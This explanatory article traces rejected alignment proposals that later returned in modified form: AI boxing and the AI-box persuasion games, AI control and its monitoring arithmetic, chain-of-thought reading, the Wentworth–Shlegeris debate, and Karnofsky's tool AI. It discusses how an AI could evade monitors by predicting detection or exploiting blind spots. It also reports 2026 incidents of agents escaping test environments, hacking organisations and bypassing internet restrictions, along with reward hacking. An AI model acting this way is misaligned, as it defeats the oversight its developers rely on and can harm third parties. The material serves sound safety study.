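# Alignment ideas declared flawed and later revived in modified form

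## What it means for an alignment proposal to be rejected and revived

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody can check its work. Critics have rejected a number of alignment proposals on argument alone, years before anyone could build the systems they were arguing about. Some of these proposals have since returned in modified form. Whether the new version repairs the original idea depends on why critics rejected that idea and what kind of AI they had in mind.

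### Alignment, superintelligence and agents

The word "alignment" has no single agreed meaning. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and note that current work tends to emphasise behaviour. The difference between behaviour and goals matters because a system could behave well throughout its training in service of a different goal that it will pursue later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Other people use the word more modestly, to mean a system's reliability at the tasks its users give it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that these rival uses often differ over which object people want to align, as well as which properties it should have. One researcher may be thinking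 of today's chatbot and another of a machine that does not exist yet. They can disagree about whether a technique works and both be right, because it may work for the chatbot but not for the future machine.

The machine that does not exist yet is usually a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It also reports an argument by Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very capable AI will tend to pursue certain intermediate objectives, such as preserving itself and acquiring resources, whatever its final objective. If they are right, a superintelligence with a slightly wrong objective would resist attempts to correct it, and safeguards would have to work even when an AI smarter than their designers tried to defeat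 them.

That claim concerns systems that pursue objectives, so whether it applies to an AI depends largely on whether the AI is an agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. A program that is asked to organise a conference and then looks for venues, writes to them, compares the replies and pays a deposit is an agent in this sense, while a program that only translates a sentence is not. Casper and colleagues also include in their definition that an agent acts with little or no human oversight.

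### Language models and reinforcement learning

Many of today's general-purpose systems are language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, then to follow instructions and work through problems in steps. The model on its own only produces text, so developers turn it into an agent by adding software that sends its text as commands to, for instance, a web browser, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next step.

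Part of the later training is reinforcement learning. The system faces a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, which assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. In a language model, the network is the policy, and an action can be a single word, a whole answer or a command to a tool. Over many trials, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make actions associated with high reward more probable.

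In most set-ups the procedure does not look at the next reward alone. It credits each action with the sum of the rewards from that moment on, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. For example, a warehouse robot might either pick up the nearest parcel, for a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or clear a blocked aisle, for a reward of 10 two steps later and nothing before then. With γ at 0.9, the parcel is worth 1 and the aisle is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, so training favours the aisle. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, so training favours the parcel. Summing future rewards therefore encourages planning, but it also means that training can reinforce an early step because of what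 it led to, whether or not anybody understood the step when the system took it.

For a maths problem, a program can check the answer and assign the reward. For advice or an essay, people compare outputs, developers train a second model to predict those people's preferences, and that model's predictions serve as the reward. Either way, the system may earn high reward through behaviour the designer did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding system may edit the tests instead of fixing the program.

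### Four grounds for rejection

Critics reject alignment proposals on four main grounds: the proposal fails against a sufficiently capable system, it moves the difficulty elsewhere, it is not competitive, or it has a specific, demonstrated flaw. A proposal can face several of these objections at once, but they need different replies.

The most sweeping objection is that a measure works today but will stop working as AI improves. Suppose a bank has a panel of accountants check every transaction that its AI proposes. The panel works until the AI can design a fraud that no accountant would recognise. In his essay *Desiderata for AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano turns this objection into a test he calls scalability, which is whether a technique would still work just as well if the underlying learning methods became much more powerful. Many approaches would fail at some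 point as those methods improved. Christiano's example is an agent whose reward function only roughly captures what people want, which will probably fail once the agent is sophisticated enough, unless the reward function improves in step. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the same limit for training on human ratings. The raters would like to reward only true statements, but once the AI is capable enough, they can no longer tell which statements are true. Christiano admits that his test is extremely demanding, but defends it because people are easily too optimistic about exactly when a technique that does not scale will break down. The objection leaves open how well the measure would work on weaker systems.

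A different objection is that a proposal hides the hard part of the problem. For example, a plan to have a second, equally powerful AI veto the first one's harmful actions doesn't explain how to make the second AI safe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized several research plans along these lines in imaginary dialogues, warning that he was probably misrepresenting the other speakers in places. One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any chosen goal, and that truthfulness is harder to specify than most goals. Another plan was to split AI into narrow services, none of which pursues goals of its own. Soares argued that either the services would lack what makes intelligence powerful and be overtaken by other people's undivided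 systems, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.

Both replies depend on what Soares calls the sharp left turn, the expectation that an AI's abilities will at some point spread to new domains much faster than its good behaviour. Someone who doubts this premise will find the replies much weaker. Moving a difficulty is also not a flaw in itself, because it may be easier to solve in its new place. Soares allows for this when he says that a defender of truthful AI could argue that truth-telling survives the turn better than other goals, though he had not heard such an argument without asking for it.

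A safe method is competitive if it yields systems useful enough that developers would choose it over less safe methods. If ten experts had to approve every sentence a company's chatbot wrote, customers would leave for a rival with a faster chatbot. Christiano points out that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, and the only question is how much they give up. Dung and Mai give the example of a rule against building anything beyond the AI of 2010, which would be safe but which nobody would follow. They call what developers give up for safety a "safety tax". Christiano's standard is that the share of resources spent on alignment should fall towards zero as systems grow more powerful. He argues that a developer who alone adopts a resource-intensive method loses ground to whoever accepts more risk, so every extra demand on resources makes coordination between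 companies and countries harder.

An objection of this kind is a forecast about what developers will do, not a claim that the measure is unsafe. The forecast can change if the law or the source of funding changes. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might bear a safety tax that private laboratories would not.

The narrowest and firmest ground for rejecting a proposal is a demonstration that its mechanism, as specified, does not do what its designers claimed. For example, researchers might reward an AI for every error it flags in a contract and find, in trials, that it flags clauses with nothing wrong in them. A mathematical counterexample can also demonstrate a flaw. Either kind of demonstration tends to show which part of the mechanism went wrong, so it can be more useful to the people behind a proposal than a general argument that nothing of the kind will ever work.

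Each of these grounds requires more than showing that a technique can fail. In what they call an exploratory analysis, Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven general conditions under which a technique might fail. Every technique was vulnerable to at least one, so all seven would have to be rejected if a possible failure were enough. Training on human feedback was vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, yet they note that it is now used by default in many language models.

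Some researchers therefore grade proposals instead of accepting or rejecting them. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) assesses each proposal on four components. Outer alignment is whether a system that did perfectly on the training objective would be doing what people want, and inner alignment is whether training would produce an aligned system. The other two cover competitiveness, meaning how efficiently developers could train the system and how well it would then perform.

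### Why the early verdicts rested on argument

Critics had to judge whether a safeguard would hold by reasoning about what a superintelligence would be able to do. The simplest reason is that they had no superintelligence to test. For a long time, they did not even have a weaker machine that could hold a conversation on any subject or carry out a long task from a written instruction.

Better systems have removed only part of this obstacle. *AI safety strategies landscape*, an overview posted on the Alignment Forum, points out that many of the feared failures would appear only in more advanced AI, so developers' success in training GPT-4 to follow instructions might tell us little about the most worrying scenarios. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes finding concrete work that researchers can do today on risks from future systems as a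 central challenge, since AI will already have transformed the world by the time those risks are large. Tests can also mislead when the system under test notices them. According to Casper and colleagues, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of Claude 4.6's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated.

Christiano gives a further reason, which would apply even with better tests. People learn that most software works well enough by trying it, but this fails when an adversary is involved. He argues that an alignment method should work even in the least convenient circumstances, and that observation cannot establish this without analysis.

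Researchers disagree about how much such analysis can establish. In the comments under his post *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), John Wentworth (johnswentworth) argued that people often have plenty of real-world evidence about close analogues of a proposal and do not need what he called an "Official Experiment" to judge it. Quintin Pope replied that reasoning correctly without one is very difficult. Both points seem right within limits. An argument about an unbuilt system can be sound, but only if its assumptions about that system are true, and for years nobody could check them.

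### Revivals, and what becomes of the old objection

A rejected proposal is revived when it returns with a change to its goal, assumptions or mechanism. The change may answer the old objection, avoid it or leave it unresolved, and the example of the bank's panel of accountants can illustrate all three outcomes.

Suppose somebody gives the accountants a method that exposes any fraud, however clever the AI that designed it. This answers the objection, because the panel can now do what critics said it could not. Suppose instead that the bank keeps the panel as it was and announces that it will use it only with AI systems no better at fraud than a good accountant. The critics are still right about superintelligence, but the bank has avoided their objection by no longer claiming anything about superintelligence. If the bank merely hires more accountants and buys them faster computers, while still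 promising safety against any AI, the objection stands.

A revived proposal can legitimately avoid an objection by claiming less. A safeguard that works up to a known limit may be well worth having, provided that somebody can tell where the limit is and has a plan for what comes after it. The danger is that people forget the narrower claim once the experiments go well. Good results with today's models cannot resolve an objection about much stronger ones. A revival may also resolve one objection and leave another untouched, for instance by repairing a demonstrated flaw in a way that is too expensive for any developer to adopt.

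A revival also differs from a resemblance. An idea is revived when somebody proposes it again as a way of making AI safe, with an identifiable part changed. A system that merely resembles the old idea shares a feature with it but was built for other reasons, so the old safety argument may not apply. For example, a spam filter only answers one question about each email, but its success doesn't support the theory that question-answering machines are safe. If critics argued that no useful machine could have a certain feature, a useful machine with that feature is evidence against their claim, but not evidence that the feature makes AI safe.

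Boxing isolates an AI from the outside world except through a narrow, supervised channel. It returned as AI control, a family of safety measures meant to hold even if the AI is misaligned and works against them. Language models resemble both tool AI, which works out and displays options but leaves the choice and the action to people, and oracle AI, which only answers questions, but whether they count as a revival of either idea is debatable. Myopic training reinforces each action only by its immediate reward. *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, revived it and added an overseer's judgement of the action's prospects to the reward. AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, was redesigned after researchers demonstrated a flaw in it.

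## Boxing an AI, and its return as AI control

Boxing an AI means isolating it, much as a laboratory keeps a dangerous virus in a sealed room. Developers could study a boxed AI's answers to their questions and decide later whether to give it more freedom. LessWrong, an online forum whose members have debated the idea for years, lists two challenges: stopping the AI from acting on the outside world, and stopping it from persuading someone to let it out. The best-known tests of boxing concerned persuasion.

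### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky offered to play the part of a boxed AI with people who believed that no argument could make them release one. The other player, the gatekeeper, could let the AI out and had to talk to him in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper still refused at the end, Yudkowsky would pay $10. Nathan Russell played in March and David McFadzean in July, when the sum was $20, and both let him out. Other people then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three of them, won the first game, lost the next two and stopped, with three wins in five games overall.

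After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down fuller rules. The AI player could lie and use any argument, but could not offer real money or make real threats. The AI player won only if the gatekeeper released the AI voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words or accepting the plans for a dangerous machine did not count. The gatekeeper could keep refusing without giving a reason, but could not leave early, consult friends or destroy the AI before the time was up. The AI player decided the outcome of any test the gatekeeper ran, so if the gatekeeper demanded a cure for cancer, the AI player could declare that the AI had supplied one. Neither player could reveal anything except the result unless both agreed.

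Five games are enough to show that a gatekeeper can be persuaded to let the AI out. The first two gatekeepers had said they found it hard to imagine what would change their minds, yet another human persuaded each of them in a single chat. This is evidence against the view that firm resolve makes a box secure.

The games are much weaker evidence of how often such persuasion works. Yudkowsky won three of the five, which would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% (the usual 95% confidence interval) even if he had chosen his opponents at random, and he had not. Money may also have mattered, since he won both games played for small sums but only one of the three played for large sums. The gatekeeper who lost that one later wrote that he had intended to be indifferent to the stakes because he was interested in the methods, and that he still supported boxing where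 it made sense.

Other people who played the AI also had mixed results. According to LessWrong, Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself, and like Yudkowsky he won many but not all of them. A player using the name Tuxedage reported three wins and three losses by the end of 2013.

Yudkowsky withheld the transcripts so that sceptics could not read the winning argument and claim that it would never have worked on them. As a result, nobody else can check how closely the players kept to the rules, or whether the same approach would work on a trained guard. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

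The games also differed from a real box, where escape would be easier in some ways and harder in others. A real superintelligence would be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky, could work on its guards for years, and might escape by a trick instead of persuading them to release it. But a real laboratory could require several people to agree before opening the box, and could check whether the cancer cure worked. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers among the variants that other people might try. His own games tested a box with one guard who had sole authority to open it, a weak design but one that people had seriously proposed.

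Even a low success rate is worrying if the AI can keep trying. If each conversation carries a 1% chance of release, the chance of at least one release in 100 conversations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. One participant in a later forum discussion argued similarly that a 1% chance of persuasion limits the security of the whole box to 99%, however good the other safeguards are. Another replied that other measures could make the AI less likely to try at all, for instance if a failed attempt would leave it worse off. Work on AI control later developed this idea.

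### Capability control and the limits of confinement

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom classed boxing as a form of capability control, which limits what an AI can do, as distinct from motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists three other main kinds of capability control. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation is in its interest. Stunting restricts its abilities or its information. Tripwires test the AI without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary. In a summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher notes that Bostrom wants any such measure in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards.

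The guide also objects that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without giving people a safe way to use its full abilities. A careless developer can overtake a careful one by building an AI without a box. On this view, boxing is much like slowing down AI research. It helps for a while, but only if somebody uses the time to find a better solution.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, addressed the philosopher David Chalmers's problem of how to let people benefit from a superintelligence without letting it leak out. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), he reviewed existing solutions and their shortcomings and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm from a superintelligence.

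Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, considered confining an AI more temporarily, to test it before anyone relies on it. They warned that testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks, might itself be unsafe. Some natural designs would give the system an incentive to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into doing something dangerous. Yampolskiy (2022) later argued, in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. This is compatible with his earlier hope of delay, since a box that eventually fails may still hold for long enough to be useful.

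Even a better-built box has to let some information out, because an AI that communicates nothing is safe but useless. Once people act on what the AI tells them, it affects the world through them. Even a single yes-or-no answer lets the AI choose between two courses of action, and 20 such answers let it choose among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) examines this problem for oracle AI, a kind of box in which the system can only answer questions. Armstrong points out that people would still be vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or could come to depend on the oracle. He still considers an oracle strictly safer than an unconfined general AI, and recommends extra layers of precaution.

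An AI that thinks much faster than its guards is harder to contain. In 1993, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He argued that, given years of their own time, the prisoners could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. At that ratio, a conversation that lasted two hours for the guard would give the AI about 228 years to think.

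The argument is strongest where people must act on answers they cannot check, such as an economic policy or a new drug design. It is weaker for a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify line by line. The danger of a boxed AI's output therefore depends on how well people can inspect it, and critics who treated all useful output alike overlooked some of the safer uses.

LessWrong's entry on boxing reflects a common view that a box is unlikely to hold an AGI in the long term but may add some safety. Some people who took part in the debate recall that safety researchers largely stopped arguing for boxes, so AI companies felt no pressure from them when the companies began connecting models to the internet. Others reply that people agreed only that boxes would not hold for long, not that they shouldn't be used as a stopgap.

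### What AI control changed

Like boxing, AI control is motivated by the possibility that developers will have to work with an AI they cannot trust. Its advocates think AI companies could make their safety measures hold against such an AI without a fundamental research breakthrough.

That confidence depends on a change of target. Advocates make the claim for early systems powerful enough to transform research or the economy, not for a mature superintelligence. Critics and supporters alike usually picture these early systems as near human ability. Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control, says the techniques would probably still reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" systems, but he concedes that the term is vague. Control also has to work for only a limited time. Its supporters hope to use the early systems to produce trustworthy successors, after which they would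 no longer need to treat every AI as a possible enemy.

The aim also changed. Boxing was chiefly meant to prevent harm and left the awkward question of how useful a boxed AI would be for later, whereas control starts from the useful work. For example, a company might have a possibly hostile AI write software all day while people and other programs inspect what it writes and limit what it can reach. The idea predates the name "AI control". *Superintelligence 13* pointed to a scheme by Paul Christiano for using an unfriendly AI to solve some kinds of problems safely, and suggested "uses for a malicious but constrained AI" as a research topic.

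The standard of evidence changed most. Control researchers assume that a model is hostile and ask whether the safeguards would still hold. They do not rely on its good behavior so far, since a deceptively aligned model would behave well too. They have people or another model play the attacker and measure how often the safeguards fail. The AI-box games, with Yudkowsky as the attacker, were an early test of this general kind. But the games did not provide the many trials or the record for staff to examine that a company needs when it relies on such tests.

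Control mostly avoids the old objection to boxing. Its advocates do not deny that a superintelligence might still talk its way out or hide an escape route in helpful advice. They partly answer the objection about useful output by allowing the output and trying to inspect it before anyone relies on it, but this works only while the inspectors can understand it.

### How capability changes the odds of detection

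The arithmetic of repeated attempts, which counted against the box, can also count against the AI. Suppose a monitor has a 30% chance of catching each attempt to do something forbidden, and that the attempts are independent of each other. The chance that ten attempts all go unseen is then

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028,

or about 3%. A monitor that misses most individual attempts will still probably expose an AI that keeps trying. If p is the chance of catching each attempt, the AI gets away with (1 − p)/p attempts on average before its first failure, which for a 30% monitor is about 2.3.

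| Chance of catching each attempt | Chance that ten attempts all go unseen | Average number unseen before the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 35% | 9 |
| 1% | 90% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 999 |

These odds help only if a few undetected attempts are tolerable. An AI that slips small errors into a company's software could make two or three attempts before anyone noticed, and the company could then repair the damage. If a single success would be catastrophic, the relevant figure is the 70% chance that the monitor misses the first attempt. Catching an attempt also does little good if the company keeps using the AI unchanged.

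The 30% chance of detection depends on the AI's ability as well as the monitor's. An AI that can predict what the monitor will notice can hold back whenever it expects to be caught, so it faces almost no chance of detection when it does act. If that chance is 0.1% per attempt, the same ten attempts all go undetected 99% of the time.

The assumption of independence can also fail. A monitor might always recognise 30% of the possible kinds of misbehaviour and never recognise the other 70%. It would still catch 30% of attempts picked at random, but if an AI picked one kind at random and repeated it ten times, the chance that all ten would go unseen is 70%, rather than the 3% that independence implies. An AI that knew which kinds the monitor misses would never be caught. A test that measures only the average detection rate cannot distinguish this monitor from one that has an independent 30% chance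 of catching each attempt, so control researchers need attackers at least as resourceful as the AI they plan to deploy. Once the AI is more resourceful than any attacker they can find, the measured rate is no longer a good guide to the real one.

### Reading the AI's reasoning

A monitor that sees only actions has to guess their purpose. An AI that copies a folder might be making a backup or preparing to send the files elsewhere. Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and a person or a second model can read these steps along with the actions. If the text mentions a plan to get around a restriction, the monitor has a reason to intervene before the AI has finished. In the arithmetic above, readable reasoning raises the chance of catching each attempt.

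That benefit depends on the text reflecting what actually leads to the action, which isn't guaranteed. Training could weaken the connection if developers reward reasoning that looks harmless, because this reinforces harmless-looking text and may not improve the model's behaviour. Claude 4.6 remarked that it was being evaluated when Apollo Research tested it, but if a model recognised a test without saying so, the testers would see a good result and have no warning that the model knew it was being tested.

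A model may also produce more reasoning than people can read. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), imagines that developers make models more capable by having them reason at vastly greater length. The record would then resemble the written output of a simulated society. People could read only a tiny fraction of it, and spot checks would help little because each passage would depend on so much context. Summarising the record accurately would itself be a hard research problem. Some part of the society would probably be discussing deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned. The society's writing might also be a poor guide to its effects, much as a charity's staff can endlessly discuss reducing poverty while their work has quite different results.

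In July 2026, a test at OpenAI produced a small version of this problem. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One person reading an item a minute would need about 29 working weeks to read them all. METR was able to form a view afterwards of what the agents had been trying to do, but a person reading at that speed could not have raised the alarm in time, and a company that uses another AI to do the reading has to trust that AI.

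### Wentworth's case against control research

Wentworth objects mainly to the priorities of control research. He argues that even if control succeeds, it addresses only a small part of the danger.

Wentworth's simplified model has two stages. The first is early transformative AI, which is roughly human in ability and could greatly speed up research. The second is superintelligence, which he expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody solves some hard technical problems first. Control research deals with scheming (deliberate deception by an AI with its own goals), and only at the early stage. He thinks the early systems were never likely to be what kills people, and that they matter because developers will rely on them to align superintelligence.

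In the failure he considers most typical, a company asks its early AI, which isn't scheming, to work out how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company's researchers cannot tell, because they don't understand the problem deeply and cannot safely build a superintelligence to test the answer. They believe they have a solution, go ahead, and discover the mistake too late or never. In one variant, the AI flatters the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. In another, somebody examines the AI with good tools and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, but its research is still wrong.

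He also doubts that lessons from control would carry over to superintelligence, and notes that most control researchers don't expect their methods to carry over. He thinks adding more stages between early AI and superintelligence doesn't help, because each generation of AI would have to correctly solve alignment for the next, and stopping the first generation from scheming would not ensure that.

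Shlegeris called this a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but not a good argument for giving control less than, say, 20% of the total effort on AI safety. He thought it was clearly worth preventing early AI from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale, whatever happened later. He also counted getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, though he admitted his field had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was technically simpler. He thought control would also stop some failures that involve no scheming. He had no detailed estimate to support the importance he gave to scheming, and said making one would require complicated forecasts.

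One commenter put invented numbers on the dispute. If r₁ is the risk of catastrophe at the early stage and r₂ the risk at the later one, the chance of surviving both is

S = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

The commenter set r₁ at 10% and r₂ at 99%, which gives a 0.9% chance of survival. He supposed that spending a billion dollars on control would halve r₁ to 5%, while spending it on alignment would lower r₂ to 98%. Control would then raise the chance of survival to 0.95%, and alignment to 1.8%. He concluded that both were worth the money. But by his figures, alignment spending adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival, which supports Wentworth's view of the priorities.

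Wentworth's conclusion depends on r₂ being very high and on the two risks being separate. Any reduction in r₁ is multiplied by 1 − r₂, so control looks almost worthless when later catastrophe is nearly certain. If r₂ were 20%, halving r₁ would add four percentage points to the chance of survival. Control's supporters also expect the early stage to affect the later one. If the controlled AI did enough good research to lower r₂ from 99% to 98%, control would raise survival to 1.9%, slightly more than the alignment spending does. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether researchers could recognise good alignment work if a controlled AI produced it.

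Another commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* thought developers could avoid the hardest version of this problem by using the early AI to help produce AI that is trustworthy and capable enough to take over from human safety researchers without being superintelligent. This is a smaller step than aligning a superintelligence directly, and people might be able to check it. A critic in the same discussion agreed that this improved the prospects but was nervous about trusting such systems enough to stop monitoring them.

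Another commenter worried that companies would use controlled AI to speed up the race to superintelligence at least as much as to make it safe, so control would not help safety catch up unless somebody also secured a pause. Shlegeris replied that the same objection applies to anything that gives AI developers more options at that stage, though he allowed that it might still be right. The commenter answered that it applies to most alignment plans that do not include a pause, and Shlegeris said that control was not presented as a complete plan.

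Another concern was that control might prevent the small disasters that would otherwise frighten people into taking the larger danger seriously. Shlegeris answered that the same could be said of alignment research, and that control might catch an AI misbehaving, which would itself be a warning.

About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found where they disagreed but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Their exchange contained little evidence on the question because neither had a relevant system to examine.

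### The containment failures of 2026

In 2026, agents from two leading AI companies escaped the environments in which the companies were testing or training them. The first case to become public was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026), the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. METR investigated and concluded that about 700 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

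OpenAI took a two-week pause from training its latest models for deployment, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

Anthropic had a similar problem over a longer period. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). Reuters reported that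 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026).

Trouble at OpenAI continued after the pause. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped the run and within five days announced a much broader pause, covering all other training and evaluation of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), linked the pause instead to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. It also reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident that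 additional safeguards were in place.

These events support one part of the old case against boxing, since environments that developers believed to be sealed were not. But the failures came from faulty set-ups and inadequate restrictions, rather than the argument no guard could resist that the AI-box games had led people to worry about. The events are more relevant to control than to the old debate because they didn't require superintelligence and involved roughly the kind of AI that control is supposed to handle.

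The incidents give supporters of AI control good evidence that the problem is real, but little evidence that companies are managing it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. If each of the 700 agents had even a 1% independent chance of setting off an alarm that led OpenAI to contain them, the chance of no such alarm would have been less than 0.1%. The delay suggests that all the agents benefited from the same gap in oversight, such as a part of the system that nobody was watching closely.

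Wentworth's argument mostly still holds. He never denied that early AI could cause trouble, and nobody has shown that these agents were pursuing a long-term plan against their developers. The motive METR describes resembles reward hacking more than scheming, which fits his expectation that scheming will not be the main problem. It also fits Shlegeris's claim that control can guard against failures that don't involve scheming, because better monitoring would have helped whatever the agents' motive. Wentworth is most afraid of research errors that nobody notices, such as a subtle mistake in an alignment proposal, and a break-in at another company is easier to notice than that.

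The worry that control might suppress useful warnings looks more substantial after 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused work only when failures became visible. The first warning had only a brief effect, however. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and had another incident 23 days later.

In late September, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests gave the company a reason to hold the model back before the public could use it, which is what advocates of control want from testing.

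## The 2012 dispute over tool AI and oracle AI

Boxing starts from the assumption that an AI has goals of its own, so people must hold it back. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned that assumption. He was assessing the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), where Yudkowsky worked, as a possible recipient of donations. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued, among other criticisms, that the institute seemed to have overlooked the difference between an AI that people use as a tool and one that acts as an agent.

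### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. The program scores many routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick the driver, because it has no overall goal that deception would serve.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprints this part of the critique, includes his definitions of a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. In both, the system first calculates, from a fixed body of data, which action would maximise some parameter P. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it in a form people can understand, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from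 the execution, they can replace the instruction to execute the action with an instruction to display it.

Karnofsky thought tools should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", since practically all software could run as a tool and usually did. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any. He expected a tool to be far safer than an agent and still extraordinarily useful. It might help people learn how to build a safe agent, which would make the institute's existing theory unnecessary.

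He considered a tool distinct from an oracle. He wrote that the institute's discussions he had seen described oracle AI as a hostile AI trapped in a box. In a dialogue he had taken part in the year before, it was interpreted as an AI with a carefully designed desire to answer helpfully. A tool in his sense would have no desires, helpful or hostile. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be an ordinary mistake.

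Karnofsky had already heard several objections. Some people expected advanced AI to come from a program that rewrote its own code, and thought such a program would inevitably be an agent. Karnofsky replied that people could improve a tool over a set number of rounds and still have a tool at the end. Others pointed out that gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky's tool would treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, display a recommendation to collect it. Still others thought developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would ignore the institute's safety theory too, so the remedy was to stop such people from launching unsafe agents. This answer leaves a weakness in the case for tool AI, because it allows that tools might be safe and still be outcompeted by agents.

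### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky had argued, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, that an AI built only to answer questions would still need goals in order to decide how to think. Karnofsky quoted the argument and found it vague. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, commented under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that he thought the objection about tools was wrong but that the institute had not answered it clearly in writing. Yudkowsky then wrote a long reply.

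Yudkowsky first argued that a safe tool would be difficult to build. In a dialogue with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published by GiveWell (2011), Karnofsky had sketched his idea as a program of a few lines. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts the outcome of every possible action and reports the action with the best score. Yudkowsky called four parts of this "magical", meaning that nobody had explained how they would work: understanding what the user wants, predicting the world, finding good plans without trying every one, and explaining the choice.

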